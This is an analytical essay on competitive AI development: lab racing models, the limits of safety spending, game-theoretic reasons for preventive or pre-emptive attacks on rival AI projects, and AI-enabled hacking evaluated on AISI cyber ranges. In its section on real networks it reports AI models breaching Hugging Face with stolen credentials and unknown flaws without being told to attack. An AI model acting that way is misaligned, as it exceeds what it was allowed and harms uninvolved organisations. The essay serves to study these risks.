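*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives some idea of how much of the problem comes from shared harm and how much from the prize for winning. It models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. When they race, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. Removing the prize would eliminate over 90 per cent of that difference, even if the labs still ignored the risk they imposed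 on each other. The prize's share is 65 per cent when averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, and 44 per cent if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75. These figures are illustrative and fitted to a published scenario, but they suggest that shared harm is only part of the explanation and that labs willing to take such risks must want very badly to win.

### Whether safety work slows development

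Both *Racing to the Precipice* and *The Suicide Region* assume that safety puts a competitor at a disadvantage. In the first, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score, and in the second, safety comes only from waiting. Neither is true of all safety work. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page argued that developers will have to make AI safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. An army has no use for a planning system that ignores orders, and customers won't pay for a coding agent that deletes their files. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to fix failures that users can see, but much less reason to check whether an AI is behaving well only until it has a chance to escape control.

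Safety work can also compete with revenue rather than speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a racing laboratory devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, 45 per cent to serving customers and 5 per cent to safety. It could quadruple its safety research by serving fewer customers. That would cost it revenue, but its models would improve just as fast.

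In the same model, making every laboratory spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the one from slowing down together, which lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent. Safety research in the model has diminishing returns to computing power, and half of its normal progress needs only time, with no dedicated computing. If real safety research works this way, the precautions a state can take without losing speed are worth having but leave most of the danger in place.

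Delay has its own risks. The model separates the danger of training a stronger AI system from the danger of having a powerful one in use. If all the danger came from use, and every system were equally dangerous, slower development would mean more months of exposure. Slowing down makes the world safer only if people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the added exposure.

### What developers have done under competition

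There is less evidence about real behaviour than there is theory, and most of it concerns companies. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. The decision doesn't show that competition was the reason, or that the work stopped. A revision to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is more direct evidence. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival, but the revision still made its precautions depend partly on what its competitors do, which is the mechanism Armstrong and colleagues describe.

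Company leaders have said that competition keeps them from slowing down. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

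These statements are easy to make, and critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is less cynical but still assumes self-interest. A company may want rules for the whole industry because they would let it be more careful without losing ground. Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so they have the same incentive to hurry as before.

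Experiments can isolate the effect of competition, though only with low stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs, and an unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. For players who kept making unsafe moves, the risk of a setback could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. The researchers had expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one, though this finding came from an unplanned analysis and needs repeating. The experiment doesn't test Tan's argument about shared harm, because a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk. If anything, it is more worrying that many players took the risk anyway.

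For states, the best evidence is historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that scientists in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme said that fear of a rival catching up had pushed them to favour performance over safety. An anthrax leak from the Soviet programme later killed scores of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. On the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations. The project's scientists showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them were still worried when they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany, the rival they had been racing, surrendered.

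## How a race can lead to preventive or pre-emptive attack

A government that fears losing the race can speed up its own project or attack its rival's with missiles, saboteurs or hackers. An attack is harder to explain, because both sides lose something by fighting and a deal would spare them those losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 30 to each on average, and both would prefer any division that gives them more than 30. Rational states should fight only if something stops them from agreeing on such a division.

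James Fearon, who also doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, finds two obstacles to a peaceful bargain convincing. One is private information. In 1903 Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew their army was better than the Russians believed, but they could not prove it without revealing how they planned to win. A government with a powerful unreleased AI model would have the same difficulty, because a rival that saw what the model could do to its networks would know what to repair.

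The other obstacle is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both ideas to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and presents the commitment problem as the more dangerous one.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

Fearon's model has a rising state and a declining state that divide something of value every year. Suppose it is worth 1 a year and each state gives next year nine-tenths of the weight it gives this year, so that the whole future is worth 10. The rising state would win a war half the time this year and 80 per cent of the time from next year on. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on, and fighting costs each side 1. The declining state can reason as follows:

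1. If it fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4.
2. If it fights next year, it expects a fifth of 10, minus 1, which is 1.
3. The rising state knows this, so next year it will offer terms worth only 1, and the declining state will accept them.
4. The most the rising state can offer this year is the whole of this year's value, which is 1.
5. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, and the declining state attacks.

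Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to a war worth 4 to each. But they face a commitment problem, because next year the rising state would have no reason to honour the split and nobody could force it to.

In general, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year, and c is the declining state's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. (The formula applies only while the declining state could still keep something next year by threatening to fight. Once c reaches 2 it would keep nothing, so it compares a war worth 5 − c with a peace worth 1.) War would have to cost the declining state 4, or two-fifths of everything at stake, before waiting was as good as fighting.

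The speed of a shift in power matters more than its size. If the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 50 to 80 per cent over six years, five points at a time, then under the formula the declining state never attacks, because the rising state can offset each year's decline with concessions that year. A race to AGI is therefore much more likely to cause a war if AGI changes the balance of power within a year than if armies and economies need a decade to absorb it.

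The declining state in the model fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. It does not need to expect an attack, and Fearon stresses that both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and that neither is especially greedy. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil could have driven a much harder bargain over it. China could likewise have a motive to attack American AI projects without fearing an American invasion, if it expected that it would later have to give way on Taiwan, trade and the two countries' other disputes.

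The model also implies two ways to avoid preventive war. First, if the declining state could commit itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to fight now. A secure nuclear arsenal partly provides this commitment, so anyone who accepts Fearon's later argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI should also expect less pressure for preventive war. Second, the rising state can give away part of its new strength, as European powers did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries when they let rivals take territory to balance their own gains. A state with AGI could similarly share chips or models, though it would have to share enough to affect the balance of power.

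Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline mainly made them more willing to gamble.

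### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Pre-emption can occur without a shift in power. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

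Suppose a state's payoffs are these, and its rival's are the same:

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State strikes** | 8 | 3 |

This is a trust dilemma, since neither state wants to strike a rival that will hold back. Let q be the chance that the rival strikes. Holding back is worth 10(1 − q) on average and striking is worth 8(1 − q) + 3q, so even a state with no hostile aims should strike if it believes q is above 40 per cent.

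Schelling asked whether a little suspicion could grow by feeding on itself. In his simplest model, each side has a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness, and the suspicion does not grow. It has no effect until that chance passes a threshold, and then both sides are certain to attack. With the payoffs above and a 20 per cent chance on each side, holding back is worth 8 and striking is worth 7, so both sides hold back, and each can predict that the other will. But if one side has a 50 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other has none, the rational side strikes in self-defence. Its rival can predict this, so it strikes too, even when it is rational.

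A more sensitive warning system catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, which can lead a state to attack a rival that was not attacking it. The rival then has more to fear and makes its own system more sensitive, which gives the first state more to fear. Both would be safer if they made their systems less sensitive together, but neither gains by doing so alone. Intelligence agencies watching for a rival's breakthrough in AI could fall into the same pattern, because the signs they can see, such as a jump in a data centre's power use or a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing, have many innocent explanations.

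Fearon is sceptical of the spiral because he finds it far-fetched that two states which both prefer peace would be unable to say so. He cites the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries would never get into this position. Fearon takes more seriously a case in which each side wants to strike, which he compares to two gunslingers who would each rather shoot the other in the back than live in peace. Whether peace is possible depends on the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if its rival does. No peaceful bargain can hold if that gap is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. If the chances are 70 and 40 per cent, for example, peace fails when the combined costs are less than 30 per cent of the stakes.

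The combined damage from a war between nuclear powers would normally far exceed the stakes, so no advantage from going first would be enough to rule out a peaceful bargain. The exception is a strike that destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, because it would reduce the damage to the attacker as well as improve its odds of winning. The danger of pre-emption in an AGI race therefore depends heavily on whether AGI makes such a strike possible, or leaders think it does. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of going first, they didn't reason that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes war more likely by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

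In an AGI race, the commitment problem could create the suspicion that Schelling's model starts from. If China were losing badly, the United States would have to consider that China might attack American data centres. It could then be tempted to hit Chinese missiles or hacking units first, and China would know this. A preventive motive on one side can thus create a pre-emptive motive on the other.

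A state can reduce this danger by making itself harder to hurt. If a surprise attack would leave it with a payoff of 2 instead of 0, it should hold back until the chance of such an attack passes 67 per cent. Schelling also points out that a state can gain by visibly limiting its ability to surprise its rival, because the rival then has less reason to strike out of fear.

### A rough test for a preventive strike

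As an illustration, suppose a government is considering an attack on a rival's AGI project. It should strike if

(cut in the rival's chance of success) × (loss avoided) > (cost of the strike) + (chance of war) × (cost of war).

Suppose a strike would lower the rival's chance of reaching AGI first by 20 percentage points. On a common scale of harm, losing the race counts as 100, the strike itself as 5 and a war as 200. The strike would then prevent an expected harm of 0.2 × 100, or 20. If it has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, its expected harm is 5 + 0.1 × 200, or 25, and the government should not attack. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected harm is 9 and it should. The harm prevented and the harm caused are equal at 7.5 per cent, and no intelligence agency could say confidently whether the risk of war was above or below that.

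These numbers are invented. A government that thought defeat would end its existence might put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, and the strike would then be worthwhile even if it were almost certain to start a war. But if the rival could rebuild quickly, the strike might lower the rival's chance of success by only 0.05. The benefit would then be 5, no more than the government would lose by striking even if there were no danger of war, so it would have no reason to attack.

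Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, provide a more careful framework. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they consider most important:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies;
- the costs of those strategies;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

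The first three correspond roughly to the loss avoided, the cut in the rival's chance and the right-hand side of the test. The fourth is missing from the test but can reverse its result. If a government thinks there is an even chance of an equally bad war later whatever it does, then provoking one now adds only 100 to its expected losses, not 200. If a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, the expected loss from striking falls from 25 to 15, and a strike that looked too dangerous becomes attractive. Fatalism about relations between the United States and China therefore makes an attack more likely.

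According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first mover's lead will last. This agrees with Fearon's model, in which a large and sudden shift in power causes war and a gradual one does not. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state can still hope to catch up.

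Even so, Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The test above suggests why the monopolist might be more dangerous. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess its value and may have better weapons and defences than its target, while a state about to lose the race has to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast.

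Uncertainty about AGI can push a government towards striking or waiting, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. It favours waiting only while the target stays vulnerable. Suppose the chance of war is 2 per cent, and a strike has an expected loss of 9 but reduces the chance of losing the race by 0.2. If the government thinks losing the race would mean a loss of either 200 or nothing, with equal probability, the average loss is 100 and striking now is worth 20 − 9, or 11. If the government waits until it knows which is true, it will strike only in the bad case, where the strike is worth 31. That case has a probability of one half, so waiting is worth 15.5. But if the rival uses the delay to disperse its data centres, and a later strike reduces the chance of losing by only 0.1, waiting is worth 5.5 and the government should strike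 at once.

### Sabotage in Root's games

A state can attack a rival's AI project by sabotage as well as by bombing. If an act of sabotage costs 1 and has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the right-hand side of the test is only 3, so sabotage is worthwhile even if it lowers the rival's chance of success by just 0.04. A government could therefore reject a missile strike and still approve a long campaign of small disruptions.

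Root models the competition between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Root then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that arrive with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and the situation less stable.

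The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. It may be because, as in Fearon's gunslinger example, a player who might not survive the first betrayal can't rely on punishing it later.

Root's last extension adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology to others. These risks could instead create conditions for cooperation, particularly to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing to build their own, so the result gives more hope for joint controls on third parties than for an end to the race.

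### What leaders believe and how to discourage an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the pace of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. The test depends only on a government's beliefs, so a government that dismisses AGI as hype will not attack even if its rival is about to dominate the world.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a dilemma from Burdette and Demelash's work. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to use force, but leaders who don't take AGI seriously won't take loss of control seriously either. To avoid provoking an attack, Mueller advises the country in front not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. He doubts that Washington could control the message, since companies looking for investors have strong incentives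 to exaggerate.

A government will launch a preventive attack only if it wants to stop its rival and decides that force is a good way to do it. Mueller thinks discussions of AGI focus too much on the first condition. Hostile governments have always been common, but wars between states are rare because leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to think AI has made the world much more dangerous. He groups the ways to strengthen deterrence into three strategies, which correspond to the terms of the test.

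**Protect and preempt.** A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by hiding, hardening or duplicating its facilities. In the example with a 2 per cent chance of war, it would have to keep an attack from cutting its chance of success by 0.09 or more, instead of 0.2. Protection is expensive, and the state pays for it in advance whether or not anyone attacks. The state has to defend laboratories, chip factories, power lines, individual researchers and the models themselves, and an attacker can choose whichever is left exposed. Protection works poorly against an attacker with very little to lose, who may try even when the odds are bad. The strategy can also include striking the enemy's weapons first, which risks starting the war it is meant to prevent.

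A state can threaten retaliation, which costs much less than guarding everything. In the same example, a threatened loss worth more than 11 to the attacker would be enough to deter it. Threatening the attacker's own AI industry might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race could be willing to lose its weaker project if its rival lost a stronger one. The threat must also be believable, and nobody would expect nuclear retaliation for a few ruined servers. If the state drew a precise red line, the attacker would know exactly how far it could go. Retaliation also doesn't deter an attacker that expects to remain unidentified, so Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks one of the few clearly desirable investments. Small, deniable attacks may do less damage than a bombardment, but they are much harder to deter.

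A state can make losing the race less frightening by reassuring and rewarding its rival. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. In the example, if the rival expected to lose 45 instead of 100 from defeat, an attack would no longer be worthwhile. The leader could share technology or be more open about its plans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further and propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. But reassurance still faces the commitment problem, because the leader could withdraw every benefit once it was strong enough. Mueller recommends rewards that continue only while both sides behave well.

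These strategies can conflict. A state can't both make its data centres invulnerable and leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and the forces it needs for retaliation may look like preparations for a first strike. Resilience avoids much of this conflict, since a spare data centre elsewhere doesn't threaten the rival. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's recommendation of dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, Frelinger and Mueller make resilience central to their strategy, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines it with mutual restraint. In the United States, however, private companies own the data centres and have little reason to pay for duplicates. A better-protected leading state might also find it easier to ignore its rival's fears. Still, resilience has the fewest drawbacks of these remedies, and it helps whether or not AGI turns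 out to be decisive.

### Why states have rarely attacked nuclear programmes

The best historical comparison is the first decades of nuclear weapons, when several governments expected a hostile rival to acquire a weapon that would permanently strengthen it. While the United States still had its monopoly, some American officers and officials wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman rejected the idea. When his navy secretary publicly advocated one in August 1950, the White House disowned the speech. By then the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb, though the CIA had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date. A government that plans to strike just before its rival succeeds may therefore wait too long.

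The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which should reduce confidence that a state with a monopoly on AGI would fight to keep it. American leaders knew from Hiroshima how powerful the bomb was. But they had few bombs, the Red Army could have overrun much of western Europe, and they thought they could contain a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. A state with AGI might not face the same limits if AGI let it win a war quickly and with few losses.

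China's nuclear programme alarmed American officials in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, possibly by force. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium and were surprised to find that it used enriched uranium. They had misjudged which plants mattered, so an attack might have failed to stop the test. State Department planners had also argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power. An attack could therefore have started an enormous war to avoid a modest loss, and it was doubtful that it would have reduced China's chance of getting the bomb.

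Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in June 1981 had much better odds. The target was a single building that a few aircraft could destroy, and Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid destroyed the reactor, but it also made Saddam Hussein more determined to have a bomb. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme, which continued until the Gulf War and the inspections that followed it.

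Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran retaliated by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacking an American base in Qatar.

None of the countries that Israel or the United States bombed had nuclear weapons. When the target was a great power, or an attack could have started a great-power war, governments considered attacking but decided against it. This is fairly good evidence that neither the United States nor China would openly bomb the other's data centres, since each could destroy the other's cities.

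An AI industry is also harder to disable than a reactor. Osirak was a single building that Iraq had bought from France and could not easily replace. The United States has many large data centres, and a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places. Mueller notes that crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take far more than a few small strikes. China's industry is more vulnerable because it has fewer chips and would struggle to replace them, but China also has nuclear forces to deter an attack.

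The nuclear comparison is less reassuring if AGI would let its first owner stop everyone else from catching up. The Soviet Union and China could tolerate America's bomb because they could build their own later. Leaders who believed a rival's AGI would rule that out would expect to lose far more by waiting than Truman or Kennedy did. The nuclear record is also a better guide to bombing than to sabotage. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that destroyed some Iranian centrifuges, and a state that hacked a rival's AI project might expect the rival not to go to war either.

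## Using early AI systems against a rival's computers

Bombing a rival's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Hacking them is less likely to, and the state that is ahead in AI may be unusually good at it. The case for using that ability early has five steps:

1. The leader's AI can break into networks that the rival cannot yet defend.
2. The lead will probably last only months, so the leader loses its opportunity by waiting.
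3. A cyber attack is cheap and deniable, so it is less likely than a bombing raid to lead to war.
4. The attack would delay the rival's AI project by long enough to matter.
5. The leader should therefore attack at once, and use the longer lead to finish first.

Delaney notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres. In their account, though, the attacker is trying to stop a rival that is racing ahead. A state that is behind has a stronger motive to attack than the leader does, but worse tools.

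The leader could also persuade itself that it was attacking for the sake of safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing the race, so delaying the rival would make an accident less likely.

### What frontier models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly the results have changed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, using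 routes AISI had not planned, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a simulated network on its own in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, whereas a Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million. But the simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. A criminal using the public version might therefore be less successful, but a government attacking a rival would presumably use a version without safeguards anyway.

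AI models' cyber abilities have been improving at an increasing rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI thinks cyber ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a state that races to AGI purely for economic reasons will also acquire a cyber weapon, and its rival will have good reason to worry.

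Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the sceptics' reply that Anthropic was exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison casts doubt on whether Mythos was unique, but models could still have become much better at hacking, and the Zero Energy results make that general trend hard to dispute.

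Evidence from real networks is less complete. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly using basic methods. In one case, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to compromise Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to attack it. A state that deliberately attacked an AI company could expect to do at least as well.

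Ordinary attackers are less advanced. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, but none of them exploited a new weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These attacks provide little evidence of what the best-equipped governments could do, because those governments would save their best tools for important targets.

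Step 1 is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown publicly that AI can reliably defeat an alert security team at a leading laboratory. Even a successful break-in may not slow the rival for long. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, were hindered by secrecy rules, and had too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. A government could therefore soon have thousands of capable hackers and still not know how much a successful attack would slow its rival.

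### How soon a rival catches up

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has roughly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and on three new cyber ranges it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

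Neither of those two models completed AISI's hardest range, so the best American models are ahead. But OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, a Chinese developer should have a comparable model in the first half of 2027. An American official who wanted to exploit the lead would have little time to plan.

A state with a short lead has reason to attack soon only if waiting would make the attack less likely to work. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, as the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues, the leader should still be able to break into its rival's computers next year, even if the rival's models are equally good by then. The attack is urgent only if the rival will use its better models mainly to improve its defences. So the more confident a government is that cyber attack will stay easier than defence, the weaker its case for attacking now.

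A short lead also makes retaliation more likely to succeed. A victim that has equally good models five months later can use them against the state that attacked it.

### Stuxnet and the length of a delay

The best-known attempt to slow a rival's strategic programme by hacking is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that Stuxnet was the likely cause.

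Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in a 2013 RUSI Journal article that the evidence was circumstantial and that the attack may even have benefited Iran. International inspectors' figures support part of her argument. Natanz produced roughly 80 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month in the year before the centrifuges were removed, and nearly 120 a month the year after.

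Production might have risen even faster without the attack. Iran had been installing centrifuges quickly until late 2009, but the number barely changed over the next year. Stuxnet could have caused this by using up spare machines and making engineers cautious, but the centrifuges were also badly designed and sanctions made parts hard to get. If the only effect was to put a ninth of the machines out of use for six months, Iran lost about three weeks of production. If Stuxnet caused the entire pause in expansion, the delay was closer to a year. The figures are consistent with any delay in that range, but two years looks too long.

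How much would such a delay be worth in a race to AGI? Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found. If the rival stands still during the delay and the leader carries on, the results are:

| Delay imposed | New lead | Leader's task length as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 3.8 |
| 3 weeks | 7.7 months | 4.4 |
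| 6 months | 13 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 19 months | 39 |

Delaying a rival by three weeks would hardly be worth the risk of a crisis, but a one-year delay would transform the race. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme span almost that entire range. The American and Israeli operation behind Stuxnet reportedly took years to prepare and had a single main target, a plant full of fragile centrifuges that Iran struggled to replace.

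### Why an AI industry is harder to delay

An AI project's computing power is spread over many sites. Even Huawei's huge data centre at Horinger holds only about 8 per cent of the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If an attack disabled the site for six months, China would lose about half a month of its total computing. To deprive China of six months of computing, an attacker would have to disable all of its computing power for six months, or half of it for a year.

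The damage could be greater if the site was training an important model. But developers regularly save copies during training, so an interruption might not destroy much work. Destroying scarce chips would do more lasting harm, but would look much more like an act of war than a network failure would.

An attacker could do more harm by corrupting research without the researchers noticing. Stuxnet worked this way for a time, breaking centrifuges without the operators seeing why. A laboratory whose experiments gave slightly wrong results might spend months on the wrong ideas. This is probably the most promising form of sabotage, but its effects would also be the hardest for the attacker to predict or measure.

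The attacker also has to know which project to target. China has four main developers. If each were equally likely to reach AGI first, an attacker that could disable only one would have a 25 per cent chance of picking the right one. Even a correct choice would delay China only until the next company caught up. If the best Chinese laboratory were two months ahead of the second-best, disabling it for a year would set China back by two months, or less if the disabled laboratory's engineers went to work for the other.

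A government may also struggle to time an attack. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the contest into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The temptation to attack should be greatest in the second phase. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together, because the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct event or one that outsiders can observe. A government might therefore attack a year too early, when the rival has time to recover, or too late, after the critical model has been copied elsewhere.

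### Defence, disclosure and retaliation

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). As of early November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting these flaws.

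But defenders have to be very thorough. Suppose a laboratory's network has 20 usable ways in, and the laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of finding and closing each one. The chance that at least one stays open is 88 per cent. If the laboratory has a 99 per cent chance of closing each, that falls to 18 per cent. A modest improvement in the defender's AI could therefore make a large difference. The example overstates the attacker's chances, because a real intruder has to get through several layers of defence without anyone noticing.

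Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker usually loses little if its AI crashes a server, but a company that lets an AI change its live systems may cause the failure it was trying to prevent. Leading AI laboratories are probably a partial exception, because they have excellent models and engineers and can use both on their own networks before anyone else has access to the models.

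The leader also reveals its capability by using it. A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and specialists around the world then analyzed it and published their findings. An AI laboratory that discovered an attack would repair the flaws it used, search for similar ones and cut important systems off from outside networks. It would also learn how good the attacker's AI was. A government that hoped to disable Chinese command networks in a war over Taiwan might therefore prefer not to reveal its best methods by attacking DeepSeek.

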